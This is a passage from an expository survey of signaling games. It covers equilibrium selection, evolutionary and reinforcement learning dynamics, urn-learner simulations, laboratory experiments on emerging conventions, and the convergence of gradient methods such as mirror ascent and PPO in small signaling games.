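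The basins under the best-response dynamics follow from the table. Workers prefer to separate only if more than $e/2$ of employers reward education, and employers prefer to reward it only if more than half of the workers separate. At $e = 1.5$, about 11% of starting points lead to separation and the rest to pooling. Separation's share is largest just above $e = 1$, where it is a third. At $e = 0.5$, about 69% of starting points lead to the hybrid, and this share approaches 100% as education gets cheaper. Wagner found the same ordering under the replicator dynamics. Across the costs he tried, the smallest share of starting points leading to the hybrid or the cycles around it was larger than the largest share leading to separation.

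Wagner also let workers choose between two levels of education, one that supports a hybrid equilibrium and one that supports separation. He set the higher level at 1.025, close to the lowest level that can separate the types. The hybrid still had the larger basin of attraction, and most populations ended up with partial information or none. He suggests that real job markets may be similar, with education a noisy sign of ability because some less able workers get it too.

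Standard economic theory gives a different answer. Its refinements, tests meant to discard implausible equilibria, usually select the Riley equilibrium, the separating equilibrium in which more able workers get just enough education that less able workers would not copy them. For instance, *Credible Deviations from Signaling Equilibria* (Eső and Schummer, 2009) shows that in a broad class of such games, the Riley equilibrium is the only outcome from which no group of senders could make an unambiguous deviation.

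Wagner's results only partly support this choice. A population that separates is most likely to reach the Riley equilibrium, but separation is unlikely. Jacobsen, Jensen and Sloth (2001) had found that learners with limited memories who make rare errors eventually spend almost all their time at the Riley equilibrium whenever the game has separating equilibria. The two results are compatible because Jacobsen, Jensen and Sloth analyzed the very long run, while Wagner asked where a population goes from a random start.

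### Free messages from a biased sender

Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel showed in 1982 that a sender can convey some information even when messages don't directly affect either player's payoff. In their game the state is a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. The receiver wants to choose an act equal to the state, while the sender wants a slightly higher one, say by 0.1. The sender can't report the exact state in equilibrium because it would exaggerate, but it can credibly say "low" for states below 0.3 and "high" for the rest. At 0.3 the sender wants 0.4, which is halfway between the receiver's responses of 0.15 and 0.65, so it is indifferent between the two messages. The receiver's average squared error is 0.031. There is also an equilibrium in which the receiver ignores the messages, and its average squared error is then 0.083.

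Refinements that rely on unexpected signals don't help here, because a babbling sender may use every message, leaving none unexpected. Economists usually assume that players use the most informative equilibrium, since both prefer it before the sender learns the state. This reasoning applies to players who can agree on an equilibrium in advance, but it doesn't show that learners would reach that equilibrium. Eső and Schummer show that their test leaves a single outcome in one version of the game.

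A simple best-response calculation also favors communication. Suppose the sender says "high" above some cutoff $x$. The receiver responds with $x/2$ to "low" and $(1+x)/2$ to "high", and the sender's best new cutoff is

$$x' = 0.15+\frac{x}{2}.$$

The cutoff moves halfway to 0.3 at each step, wherever it starts. Even if the receiver starts with nearly identical responses of 0.49 and 0.51, the sender's first cutoff is 0.4, followed by 0.35 and 0.325. Babbling is unstable under this process for the same reason as in a Lewis game with two equally likely states. If the sender wants an act more than 0.25 above the one the receiver prefers, the cutoff shrinks to zero and communication disappears. The calculation covers only two messages and players who respond perfectly to each other, so it doesn't show what slower or noisier learners would do.

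### Patient learners who experiment

*Payoff Information and Learning in Signaling Games* (Fudenberg and He, 2017) studies senders who, unlike the learners above, try signals to find out what happens. Senders and receivers live for many periods and meet a new random partner in each. A sender sees only the response to the signal they sent, so they can learn about another signal only by trying it. Patient senders will give up some payoff now for information they can use for the rest of their lives.

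These experiments determine what receivers come to believe about signals that are rare in equilibrium. Long-lived senders experiment for only a tiny fraction of their lives, but long-lived receivers still see enough experiments to learn which types make them. If type A has more to gain from a signal than type B, A tries it at least as often. An experienced receiver who sees the signal should therefore put the odds of A over B at least as high as before seeing it.

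Fudenberg and He define type A as having "more to gain" from a signal than type B if, for every strategy that a sensible receiver might use, the signal is strictly the best for A whenever it is at least as good as any other for B. They also show that senders eventually stop trying a signal if even the best sensible response would leave them worse off than in equilibrium.

One of their examples shows how this can remove a pooling equilibrium. Three quarters of senders are type A and the rest are type B. In the pooling equilibrium, both types send signal 1, which gives A a payoff of 4 and B a payoff of 6. Signal 2 would give either type a payoff of 7 if receivers responded favorably, but they respond unfavorably, which gives 3. Receivers are right to do so only if senders of signal 2 are mostly type B. But A has more to gain from signal 2, so receivers learn that at least three quarters of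 those who try it are type A. They start responding favorably, and both types switch to signal 2.

Pooling survives in another example, where workers can skip college, go to college or get a PhD, and everyone goes to college and earns a medium wage. Workers would skip college only for a high wage, but less able workers try skipping it at least as often as able ones, so employers never learn to pay that much. A PhD isn't worth its cost at any wage. Fudenberg and He prove that learning by patient players can end at equilibria like this one.

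Knowing the other side's payoffs can help or hurt learning. In one game, senders who don't know what receivers want may try a signal in the hope of a response that no receiver would choose. If the weaker type is more hopeful, receivers learn to distrust the signal, and play stays at an outcome that better-informed senders would have abandoned. In another game, informed senders know that a signal is never worth trying, so receivers get no evidence about it and never revise their initial beliefs about who would send it.

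The theory's predictions for Spence's game sometimes contradict Wagner's. Suppose education costs the less able worker 0.75, nobody gets educated, and everyone earns 1.5. An able worker who tries education could get as much as 2 − 0.375 = 1.625, but a less able one could get at most 1.25. Only able workers therefore keep experimenting, employers learn to pay educated workers 2, and pooling ends. With the same education cost, about 48% of starting points lead to pooling under Wagner's best-response dynamics.

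Part of the difference comes from how Wagner simplified the game. His employers can reward education only if they also pay uneducated workers less, and paying them less is a mistake when nobody is educated. An employer who could pay 2 for education and 1.5 without it would lose nothing, so pooling would no longer be strict. Under both approaches, pooling can last at $e = 1.5$, because neither type could gain from education at any wage.

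Fudenberg and He's necessary condition applies only to equilibria in which receivers have a strict preference after every signal in use. It therefore cannot rule hybrid equilibria in or out when the receiver is indifferent after a signal, as in the Sidney game.

### Divine equilibrium

Jeffrey Banks and Joel Sobel derived similar restrictions in 1987 without a model of learning. Their concept, divine equilibrium, limits what a receiver may conclude from a signal that no sender uses in equilibrium. If every response that would make type B at least willing to send the signal would make type A strictly prefer to send it, the receiver should not lower the odds of A relative to B. In the example with signals 1 and 2, this rule eliminates the same pooling equilibrium as learning does.

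Fudenberg and He show that every divine equilibrium passes the test that learning imposes, but some equilibria that pass this test are not divine. One reason is that the definition of divine equilibrium compares an unexpected signal only with what the sender gets in equilibrium, while a sender who is experimenting also compares it with the other signals it could try. For example, type A may have more to gain from signal 2 than type B does and still rarely try it, because signal 3 looks even more promising.

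Divine equilibrium also involves repeated elimination. Once a response is ruled out, the types are compared again without it, which may rule out more responses. Fudenberg and He's learners know each other's payoffs but don't reason through these repeated steps.

Fudenberg and He also have a stricter test. Passing it is sufficient, given some further strictness conditions, for patient learning to reach an equilibrium. An outcome that passes this test also passes universal divinity, a stronger version of Banks and Sobel's test. Learning thus supports much of the earlier reasoning about unexpected signals, but learners would stay at some equilibria that this reasoning eliminates.

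### Few types, fixed payoffs and large populations

The Sidney game and Wagner's version of Spence's game have only two types of sender and two or three signals, but real need and ability vary continuously, as do many signals. Kane and Zollman note that a hybrid in a continuous game would probably require each type to randomize over the whole range of signals, and that little is known about whether such equilibria exist. They also sampled parameters uniformly from the permitted values, so the resulting shares describe the possible games. The games that occur in nature may fall mostly in a small part of that range.

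These models also assume that payoffs never change. If the signal's cost in the Sidney example rose from 0.1 to 0.3, the hybrid equilibrium would disappear and an honest one would appear. The population would need time to respond, and in the example one circuit around the hybrid equilibrium takes about 240 units of time even when the loop is small. If costs change faster than that, the equilibria are a poor guide to what the population is doing at any moment. Fudenberg and He's learners likewise assume that the other side's behavior is stable, which is reasonable only in a steady environment.

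Large populations with random matching also remove reputation, because a child that lies today meets a different parent tomorrow and no single sender can change what receivers in general believe. When the same two players meet repeatedly, a sender can be honest until the receiver trusts it and then lie when the stakes are high, and a receiver can punish a lie by ignoring the sender for a while. The simulations by Chisausky and colleagues add chance to the large-population model, but they don't cover repeated play between the same two players, which is a different game with its own equilibria.

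## Simulations and laboratory experiments

The proofs show that a population or a pair of learners can end at partial pooling in a Lewis game with three or more states, but not how often this happens. Researchers estimate the frequency by simulating a learning process many times from random starting points and counting the outcomes. Laboratory experiments test whether people behave like the simulated learners.

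### Evolving populations

Huttegger and colleagues simulated the replicator dynamics one generation at a time. With three equally likely states, about 4.7% of random starting points led to partial pooling. When they added mutation at a rate of 1% or 0.1%, every run ended close to a signaling system.

They also simulated finite populations, where luck matters, using the Moran process. It has $M$ senders and $M$ receivers, and $M$ never changes. Each generation has two steps:

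1. One sender strategy reproduces, chosen with probability proportional to the number of senders who use it times its average payoff. The same happens among receivers.
2. One random sender and one random receiver switch to the strategies that reproduced.

Without mutation, a strategy that dies out never returns, and a run ends once all senders use the same strategy and all receivers use the same strategy. With two equally likely states and populations of 1,000, more than 98% of runs ended at a signaling system.

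The table shows the share of runs that reached signaling with three states. The numbers in brackets are the average payoffs in those runs. With mutation, a run never ends by itself, so Huttegger and colleagues stopped each one after $100 \times M$ generations and counted it as signaling if its average payoff was above 0.85.

| Population size | No mutation | 1% mutation | 5% mutation |
|---|---|---|---|
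| 10,000 | 93.4% | 94.2% (0.980) | 98.0% (0.905) |
| 1,000 | 85.6% | 91.9% (0.981) | 97.8% (0.904) |
| 100 | 41.4% | 62.9% (0.979) | 79.5% (0.907) |

Small populations do worse because they lose good strategies by chance. Each role has 27 strategies, so a population of 100 starts with fewer than four individuals per strategy, and a population of 10,000 with about 370. In the two larger populations, every run without mutation that failed to reach a signaling system ended at partial pooling, with everyone in a role using the same strategy. A better code could invade such a population, but the strategies it required had already died out.

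Mutation brings those strategies back, so more runs reach signaling, but it also lowers the payoff once a code is in place. The net effect depends on population size. With 10,000 individuals, the average payoff over all runs, including those stuck at partial pooling, falls from about 0.98 without mutation to 0.90 with 5% mutation. With 100 individuals, it rises from at most 0.81 to about 0.85.

In the largest population, 1% mutation hardly raised the share of runs that reached signaling, although it always led to signaling under the replicator dynamics. The runs probably stopped before most populations in partial pooling had time to leave it. In the equations with 1% mutation, a small departure from partial pooling grows at a rate of only about 0.003 per unit of time. The runs lasted $100 \times M$ generations, or about 150 of these units, in which a small departure grows by a factor of about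 1.6.

### Urn learners

Barrett simulated 1,000 pairs of Roth-Erev learners for each game, with each pair playing a million rounds. With three equally likely states, 9.6% of pairs failed to reach a signaling system, compared with 21.9% for four states and 59.4% for eight.

The pairs that failed still communicated. They succeeded in about 2/3 of rounds with three states and about 3/4 with four. With eight states, 54.8% of all pairs had a success rate between 0.75 and 0.875, 4.5% had one between 0.625 and 0.75, and a single pair did worse. This is consistent with most of the stuck pairs approaching 7/8 and a few approaching 6/8, since early failures keep a pair's overall success rate below its limit. So pairs get stuck more often when there are more states, but the stuck pairs usually succeed in a larger share of rounds. If those are the limits, the average long-run payoff over all pairs falls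 only from about 0.97 with three states to 0.92 with eight.

Unequal states do more damage. Barrett ran 100 pairs for each of these sets of probabilities:

| Probabilities of the three states | Reached a signaling system | Other outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 92% | 8% succeeded 2/3 of the time |
| 0.3, 0.3, 0.4 | 69% | 31% succeeded 70% of the time |
| 0.25, 0.25, 0.5 | 42% | 58% succeeded 75% of the time |
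| 0.2, 0.2, 0.6 | 12% | 80% succeeded 80% of the time, 8% succeeded 60% of the time |
| 0.1, 0.1, 0.8 | 0% | 63% succeeded 90% of the time, 37% succeeded 80% of the time |

In the last row, 37% of pairs did no better than a receiver who ignores the signals and always chooses the act that suits the common state.

Learning fails less often when there are more signals than states. In runs of 200 pairs with three equally likely states, the failure rate fell from 12% with three signals to 1.5% with four, and no pair failed with five. According to the urn theorem, partial pooling is still possible with five signals, so it must be rare.

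### Rules that forget

If urn learners get stuck because they never forget a success, rules that let old successes fade should do better.

Punishing failure is one way to make them fade. Barrett had learners add $r$ balls after a success and remove $p$ balls after a failure, always leaving at least one ball of each kind. The table shows the share of pairs that ended with a success rate above 0.8 (with four states) or 0.875 (with eight).

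| Balls added after a success | Balls removed after a failure | Four states | Eight states |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 78.1% | 40.6% |
| 4 | 1 | 89.1% | |
| 3 | 1 | 90.0% | 77.1% |
| 2 | 1 | 96.0% | 88.8% |
| 1 | 1 | 99.2% | 18.5% |
| 1 | 2 | 76.0% | |

A short calculation shows why moderate penalties work. Suppose states 1 and 2 share signal A, and the receiver answers A with act 1 with probability $q$ and with act 2 otherwise. Each time the sender uses A in state 1, the number of A balls in that urn changes on average by $qr-(1-q)p$. In state 2 it changes by $(1-q)r-qp$. Both numbers keep growing only if

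$$\frac{p}{r+p}<q<\frac{r}{r+p}.$$

Outside this range, one of the two states loses its A balls, and the sender starts trying other signals for it. With no penalty, the range runs from 0 to 1, so the learners can get stuck at any mixture. If they add two balls and remove one, the range runs from 1/3 to 2/3. If they add and remove one ball, the range disappears. The results for four states follow the same order.

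Penalties that are too harsh prevent learning. With eight states, a random attempt succeeds only one time in eight, so learners who add one ball after a success and remove one after a failure soon lose whatever they gained from an early success.

Barrett also gave learners an unreliable memory. After every round, the computer multiplied the weight of each type of ball by a random number between 0.8 and 1.2. All 100 pairs then approached perfect success, whether there were three, four or eight states. Adding noise to the sender's signals did not help. A stray signal that happens to work adds only one ball, which makes little difference to a full urn. The disturbance to memory is larger when the urn is fuller.

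Keeping the urns at a fixed size has a similar effect. In another three-state version, each urn held 3,000 balls, and whenever a success added a ball, one ball of a randomly chosen type was removed. Only 20 of 700 pairs of learners got stuck. When the learners also swapped a random ball in each urn they used, all 1,000 pairs reached a success rate of about 99.6%.

Barrett and Zollman (2008), in *The Role of Forgetting in the Evolution and Learning of Language*, compared three forgetful rules. In the first, which psychologists designed to fit human learning, past rewards lose a fixed fraction of their weight each time a learner updates them, and a payoff counts as a loss if it is lower than the learner has come to expect. They tested it on three states with probabilities 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1:

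| Fraction forgotten at each update | Average success rate | Runs with a success rate below 0.93 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 94.4% | 36.4% |
| 0.01 | 98.6% | 0% |
| 0.1 | 96.4% | 0% |
| 0.3 | 93.7% | 0% |

Forgetting involves the same trade-off as mutation. A little lets learners abandon poor codes, but too much makes them lose part of the good code.

The second rule averages each new payoff with the old ones, then favors options with higher averages. When learners gave almost all the weight to the latest payoff and strongly favored the better options, at least 99.9% of runs with three equally likely states reached a signaling system within 10,000 rounds. When they favored those options only weakly, no run reached one, because the learners' choices stayed too random.

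Under the third rule, win-stay/lose-randomize, the learner remembers only the last result for each state or signal, repeating a choice that worked and picking again at random after one that failed. Barrett and Zollman proved that such learners reach a signaling system with probability one, for any number of states and any state probabilities, as long as there are equal numbers of states, signals and acts.

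The proof shows that learners can always escape a poor code. If two states share a signal, the receiver must fail in at least one of them. After such a failure, the sender may happen to pick an unused signal while the receiver keeps the same response. A few lucky changes like this give every state its own signal, and a few more by the receiver match each signal with the right act. The learners then never fail, so they never change again.

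The random choice is essential. If learners in the two-state game always switch after a failure, both change at once and cycle forever unless they start at a signaling system. Win-stay/lose-randomize also handles errors badly. One misread signal makes both learners choose at random again, even if their code was working, and this can cause further failures.

Catteeuw and Manderick (2014) studied a related rule, win-stay/lose-inaction. Learners guess until a choice succeeds, then always repeat that choice, and failures don't change their behavior. They cannot end up pooling, because once signal A has worked for state 1, the receiver always answers it with act 1, so A can never succeed for another state.

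It is easy to work out how long this takes. If $k$ of $N$ equally likely states still lack a signal, a round adds a new one with probability

$$\frac{k}{N}\cdot\frac{k}{N}\cdot\frac{1}{N}=\frac{k^2}{N^3}.$$

Under this rule, the players establish a new signal only when the state doesn't have one yet, the sender picks a free signal, and the receiver guesses the right act. The expected waits add up to about 37 rounds for three states and 782 for eight. Most urn learners with eight states had not reached a signaling system after a million rounds. The rule's weakness is that an accidental success is permanent. If the receiver misreads signal A as B and happens to choose the right act, the sender will always use A for that state, while the receiver will associate the state with B.

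Urn learners behave almost like this if their urns start nearly empty. Suppose each urn starts with a thousandth of a ball of each kind, and a success adds a whole ball. A learner then guesses at random until its first success, and almost always repeats the successful choice afterwards. This probably explains why Barrett and Zollman found that learners get stuck much less often when the starting contents are small compared with the reward. The 9.6% failure rate for three states therefore applies to learners whose urns start with one ball of each kind and gain one ball from the first success, not to reinforcement learning in general.

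### What the frequencies depend on

Every frequency above depends on how the researchers chose the starting points. If they pick a population's shares of the 27 sender strategies at random, with every combination equally likely, the chance that some strategy starts with more than half of the population is $27/2^{26}$, or about one in 2.5 million. The 4.7% for the replicator dynamics therefore can't be used to predict what happens in populations that already have strong habits.

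The frequencies also depend on when a run stops. With four states, 95.1% of Barrett's urn learners had a success rate below 0.8 after 1,000 rounds. This fell to 32.1% after 10,000 rounds, 23.2% after 100,000 and 21.9% after a million. In smaller samples of 100 pairs, it was 17% after 10 million rounds and 19% after 100 million, a difference that could be due to chance. So most of the learners below 0.8 after 1,000 rounds were just slow, while most of those still below it after a million were stuck. Learners with unreliable memories improved later and more suddenly. A third of them were still below 0.8 after 100,000 rounds, but none were after 200,000.

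The failure rate depends on the cutoff used to define failure. Barrett gives a cutoff of 0.8 for all the urn games, but with eight states this would count pairs approaching 7/8 (0.875) as successes. The reported failure rate of 59.4% is the share of pairs below 0.875.

Simulations are most useful for comparing learning rules that start from the same initial conditions and run for the same length of time. For instance, Barrett's results are good evidence that moderate penalties help urn learners.

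### People in the laboratory

Much of the later work builds on the experiment in *Experimental evidence on the evolution of the meaning of messages* (Blume, DeJong and colleagues, 1998). Small groups of senders and receivers played the game with two equally likely states and quickly settled on a code. They had a lot of help, because after each round they saw what everyone in the group had done and could look back at all the earlier rounds. They had also practiced with states and signals that shared the labels a and b.

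Bruner, O'Connor and colleagues removed this help in *David Lewis in the Lab*. They ran 20 sessions with 12 students each, six as senders and six as receivers. A computer paired them at random in each of 60 rounds, and after each round a pair saw only its own state, signal and act. The states and signals were symbols such as @ and %, shown in random order so that no code stood out. Participants received \$7 for coming, plus \$4 for success or \$1 for failure in each of two randomly chosen rounds per treatment. In the two-state games, nobody told them how likely each state was.

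In *How signaling conventions are established*, Cochran and Barrett (2020) used much the same design in 16 sessions of 12 people but varied the number of signals. Some of their groups played 90 rounds of the hardest game. The table shows how many groups came close to the best possible code in each experiment.

| Experiment | States | Signals | Groups | Close to the best code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
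| Bruner and colleagues | 2, equally likely | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| | 2, probabilities 0.7 and 0.3 | 2 | 8 | 7 |
| | 2, probabilities 0.9 and 0.1 | 2 | 8 | 4 |
| | 3, equally likely | 3 | 10 | 3 |
| Cochran and Barrett | 2, equally likely | 2 | 8 | 7 |
| | 2, equally likely | 3 | 8 | 6 |
| | 2, equally likely | 6 | 8 | 5 |
| | 3, equally likely | 2 | 12 | 3 |

When the two states were equally likely, people behaved as the models predict. In the experiment by Bruner and colleagues, most participants were using the same code by round 30. Few groups coordinated perfectly, because some people forgot the code, experimented or refused to change. One sender kept sending the same signal in both states even though all the receivers were following a code.

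Signaling was less common when the states were not equally likely, again as the models predict. When the common state had a probability of 0.7, one group of eight ended in total pooling. At 0.9, four groups failed to reach a signaling system. One pooled completely and two nearly did. In the fourth, the receivers followed a code while the senders mostly sent one signal, which is not an equilibrium.

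The evidence for an effect of the probabilities is weak, though. If the probabilities made no difference, at least four of the five failures would still fall in the 0.9 treatment about one time in seven. Senders in that treatment also saw the rare state only about six times in 60 rounds, so some groups may have needed more practice.

The three-state game provides little evidence about partial pooling. Three of the ten groups reached a signaling system, and none reached partial pooling. The other seven mostly did better than chance but had not settled, and they were still improving when the session ended. Even if all ten had settled, there would be a 62% chance of seeing no partial pooling at the replicator dynamics' rate of 4.7%, and a 36% chance at the urn learners' rate of 9.6%.

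People learned far faster than urn learners. Bruner and colleagues simulated urn learners in groups of the same size, which took an average of 6,789 rounds to reach 95% of the best payoff with two equally likely states and 43,993 with three. The simulated learners took even longer when there were two states that were not equally likely, though people found this case easier than three equally likely states. Bruner and colleagues suggest that people expect signals to mean something because they already know how to use a language, and that this expectation is enough to help when there are only a few possible codes.

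### How people learn

Cochran and Barrett looked for the rule people were following. An urn learner in the two-state game repeats a first success with probability 2/3, but about 90% of participants repeated theirs. Yet after a few failures in a row, many participants abandoned a choice that had often worked, which an urn learner with a long record of success would almost never do.

This behavior fits a rule called win-stay/lose-shift with inertia. A learner keeps a choice until it has failed some number of times in a row, then switches to another. The number can differ between people and change during the game. Inertia corrects the main weakness of rules with shorter memories, because a single error no longer destroys a working code. It also helps players avoid the loop in which both keep switching at once, especially if one tolerates more failures than the other.

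For the seven groups that reached a code with two states and two signals, simulated learners who switched after two failures matched the groups' success rates more than eight times as closely as urn learners did. This comparison somewhat favors the switching rule because it leaves out the group that failed to reach a code. Cochran and Barrett accept that urn learning with larger rewards or with penalties might fit better than the basic version. Some participants never changed their first choices, and others used strategies the researchers could not identify.

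The games that people found hard provide better support. With three states and two signals, the best possible code succeeds in only 2/3 of rounds. Simulated urn learners nearly always reach that rate because failures don't change their behavior. People who switch after repeated failures keep abandoning codes that can't be improved on, and only three of 12 groups came close to the best result. Giving four of the groups 90 rounds instead of 60 did not help. Having more signals than states also slowed people down, although simulated urn learners in the same setup learned faster with three or four signals than with two.

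When people did switch, they often chose more cleverly than the rule requires. Senders tended to pick a signal they were not using for another state, and receivers tended to avoid giving the same response to two signals. Such choices lead away from partial pooling, so people may well reach it less often than urn learners. Testing this would require longer experiments with three or more states.

The groups also produced synonyms, much as the population models do. In 10 of the 11 groups that reached a code with spare signals, different senders used different signals for the same state. Each sender usually kept to one signal per state, and the receivers had to learn all of these signals.

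### People with conflicting interests

In *Communication Without the Cooperative Principle*, Rubin, Bruner and colleagues (2015) had people play a game in which signals cost too little to align the interests of sender and receiver. Theory predicts a hybrid equilibrium for this game, and the participants did learn to communicate partially. The published version, *Communication without common interest* (2020), reports the same result.

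Groups can convey some information while they are still learning, as seven of the three-state groups did, so partial communication alone does not show that people had reached the hybrid equilibrium. To tell the two apart, one has to check whether senders lie and receivers respond as often as the equilibrium requires, and whether these rates hold steady or cycle.

Precise predictions have had mixed success. Blume, DeJong and colleagues tested four sets of incentives in *Evolution of communication with partial common interest*, both with messages that already had a meaning and with messages that had none. Equilibrium selection criteria helped predict how outcomes changed with the incentives, but not reliably. A less precise prediction, based only on the interests that sender and receiver share, held up throughout.

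In Crawford and Sobel's game, the sender is biased and messages don't directly affect payoffs. In experiments, senders convey less information the more their interests differ from the receivers', as the theory predicts, but they also tend to exaggerate and to reveal more than they would in equilibrium. Most earlier experiments allowed only a restricted set of messages, which might have encouraged exaggeration. In *Numeric vs natural language messages in experimental cheap talk games*, people could write in their own words, and both patterns remained. Senders gained more than receivers from this freedom. People who already share a language probably bring habits of telling the truth and believing others into the laboratory, so they start much closer to informative play than a simulated population with random strategies.

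## Gradient-based learning in small signaling games

Developers train most AI systems with gradient methods. A gradient method works out how the expected payoff would change if each part of the current strategy changed slightly, then takes a small step in a direction that raises it. One standard version, entropic mirror ascent, multiplies the probability of each option by a factor that grows with its payoff and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. If a sender in some state uses signal $s$ with probability $q(s)$ and would earn $u(s)$ from it, the new probability is

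$$q_{\text{new}}(s)=\frac{q(s)\,e^{\eta u(s)}}{\sum_{s'}q(s')\,e^{\eta u(s')}},$$

where $\eta$ is the step size. When $\eta$ is small, the change is about $\eta\,q(s)\,[u(s)-\bar u]$, where $\bar u$ is the sender's average payoff in that state. This is the replicator equation again, applied separately to the sender's choice in each state and the receiver's choice after each signal. The population results are therefore a reasonable first guide to what gradient methods do.

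### Why the usual guarantees fail

Sahitaj, Tsikiridis and Bichler (2026), in *On the Convergence of First-Order Methods in Signaling Games*, asked when such methods provably reach an equilibrium. For games that fit in a payoff table, theorists often check whether payoffs push the players toward the equilibrium from everywhere. Let $q$ be both players' current strategies, $q^*$ the equilibrium, and $g(q)$ the list of how much more each option currently pays than the equilibrium choice. The Minty condition requires

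$$\langle g(q),\,q-q^*\rangle\le 0\quad\text{for every }q.$$

The brackets mean that we multiply each option's advantage by how much more often the players use it than they would at $q^*$, and add the results. If the total is negative, the payoffs push toward the equilibrium on balance.

In a two-player payoff table, each option's advantage is a linear function of the other player's probabilities. In a signaling game, the receiver's payoffs depend on beliefs about the sender's type, which Bayes' rule calculates by dividing by how often senders use the signal. When a signal is rare, tiny changes in the senders' behavior can reverse these beliefs. Suppose two types are equally likely, and type 1 sends signal 2 1% of the time while type 2 sends it 0.1% of the time. A receiver who sees signal 2 should be 91% sure that the sender is type 1. If the two types swap these percentages, that drops to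 9%, although each type has changed its behavior by less than one percentage point. If nobody sends the signal, Bayes' rule gives no answer. Proofs that rely on linear payoffs therefore don't carry over directly to signaling games.

Sahitaj and colleagues show that the Minty condition can fail even in a very easy game. The game has two equally likely types, two signals and two acts. The receiver earns 1 for the act that fits the sender's type. The sender earns 3/2 for sending their own type's signal, plus 1 if the act fits. An honest sender earns at least 3/2 and a lying sender at most 1, so every sender does better by being honest whatever the receivers do, and honest signaling is the only equilibrium.

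Now suppose that every sender lies and every receiver reads the signals the wrong way round, so that the acts still fit. For each type, lying pays 1/2 less than honesty. After each signal, the reversed reading pays the receiver 1 more than the honest one. The total is

$$-\tfrac12-\tfrac12+1+1=1,$$

which is positive, so the condition fails. More generally, if a share $l$ of each type lies and a share $r$ of receivers reverse each signal, the total is $8lr-5l-2r$. When $l$ and $r$ are equal, it is positive only if both are above 7/8.

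Learners still reach honesty from this corner. Senders always move toward honesty, and receivers follow once most senders are honest. Until then, receivers may move further from the equilibrium, which the Minty condition does not allow. The condition's failure means it can't be used to prove convergence, but it doesn't show that learning fails.

In this example, the condition would fail even without Bayes' rule. Both signals are equally common at the bad corner, so an ordinary gradient, which weights each choice by how often it comes up, would only halve the total. The condition also fails in any game with two strict equilibria, because the payoffs at each one push away from the other. Every Lewis game has at least two signaling systems, which are strict equilibria, so no Lewis game satisfies the condition.

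### A guarantee close to strict equilibria

Variational stability is a weaker condition that only requires the same total to be zero at the equilibrium and negative near it. *Survival of the strictest* (2021) shows that in finite games with a payoff table, an equilibrium is variationally stable exactly when it is strict.

The main theorem of Sahitaj and colleagues extends this to signaling games. If senders use every signal, an equilibrium is variationally stable if and only if it is strict. Their games have as many signals as types, and no player mixes at a strict equilibrium, so each type must have its own signal. Existing theorems then guarantee that two families of gradient methods reach the equilibrium if they start close enough: mirror descent, which includes mirror ascent, and dual averaging, which bases each choice on the sum of all past payoff gradients.

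The proof compares two effects. Let $d$ be the distance from equilibrium, measured by adding up the changes in all the probabilities. Let $\delta$ be the smallest loss from any single deviation at the equilibrium, and let $L$ limit how fast these losses change as the players move away. Then

$$\langle g(q),\,q-q^*\rangle\le-\frac{\delta}{2}\,d+L\,d^2,$$

which is negative if $d$ is between zero and $\delta/(2L)$. Strictness makes $\delta$ positive. If a player were indifferent between two options at the equilibrium, shifting from one to the other would give a total of zero, so the equilibrium would not be variationally stable.

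The theorem gives a formula for $L$:

$$L=\max\left\{\bar u_S,\ \frac{2\bar u_R}{\pi_{\min}}\right\}.$$

Here $\bar u_S$ and $\bar u_R$ are the largest changes in the sender's and the receiver's payoffs that a departure from the equilibrium act can cause, and $\pi_{\min}$ is the probability of the rarest type. Rare types shrink the guaranteed region because they make the receiver's beliefs more sensitive.

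In the two-type example, lying lowers the sender's payoff by 5/2 at equilibrium and a wrong act lowers the receiver's by 1, so $\delta=1$. A change of act alters either player's payoff by at most 1, and each type has probability 1/2, so $L=4$. The radius is therefore 1/8, while the largest possible distance is 8. If we choose at random the four probabilities that describe the players' behavior, the chance of landing within that radius is about one in 1.6 million. The formula is very conservative. When $l$ and $r$ are equal, it covers only values below 1/64, although the payoffs push toward honesty for values up to 7/8.

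Sahitaj and colleagues also have a global result for games in which each type prefers its own signal whatever the receiver does and the receiver has a single best reply to each honest signal. In these games, which include the example, certain regret-minimizing algorithms converge to honest signaling from any starting point. The guarantee is for play averaged over time, not for where play ends. It is also weak evidence about equilibrium selection, because these games have only one equilibrium.

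### Experiments with four algorithms

Sahitaj and colleagues then tested four methods on small games:

- *Projected gradient ascent* takes a step and moves the result to the nearest valid set of probabilities.
- *Mirror ascent* is the multiplying rule above.
- *Optimistic mirror ascent* takes an extra step on the assumption that the next payoffs will resemble the latest ones.
- *Proximal policy optimization* (PPO) is a standard policy-gradient method for training AI systems by reinforcement learning. It samples plays of the game, makes choices that did better than expected more likely, and limits how much each update can change the strategy.

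The first three methods use exact expected payoffs, while PPO uses only the rewards from 512 sampled plays per round. Each combination of game and method had 50 runs from random starts and 50 from starts near a chosen equilibrium. A run succeeded if it ended within 0.01 of a target equilibrium. The table shows the success rates from random starts.

| Equilibria in the game | Projected gradient | Mirror ascent | Optimistic mirror ascent | PPO |
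|---|---|---|---|---|
| One, separating | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| One, pooling | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Pooling and separating | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Two separating | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Several pooling | 82% | 82% | 84% | 98% |
| One, hybrid | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| One, separating (four types) | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| One, hybrid (four types) | 0% | 0% | 82% | 0% |

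For the two-type separating game in the first row, the formula again gives a radius of 1/8, yet every random start succeeded, and the proof explains only a tiny part of that. But the games with a single separating or pooling equilibrium are easy tests, because each type has one signal that is best whatever the receiver does. The games with several equilibria are more informative about which equilibrium learning selects.

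The game with both pooling and separating equilibria is a version of Spence's game in which 60% of workers are able. Employers pay a wage of 0 or 2, and education costs an able worker 1 and a less able worker 3. In the pooling equilibrium, nobody gets educated and everyone earns 2. In the separating equilibrium, only able workers get educated. Sahitaj and colleagues found that the starting point, rather than the algorithm, determined which equilibrium a run reached. They do not report how often runs reached each one.

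The payoffs give a rough estimate of how often mirror ascent with small steps reaches separation. Separation is most likely if less able workers never get educated and employers always pay educated workers 2. Able workers then gain from education if fewer than half of employers pay uneducated workers 2, and employers do better to pay uneducated workers 2 if fewer than a third of able workers get educated. Even under these favorable assumptions, only about 64% of starting points lead to separation, so pooling should result from at least 36% of random starts.

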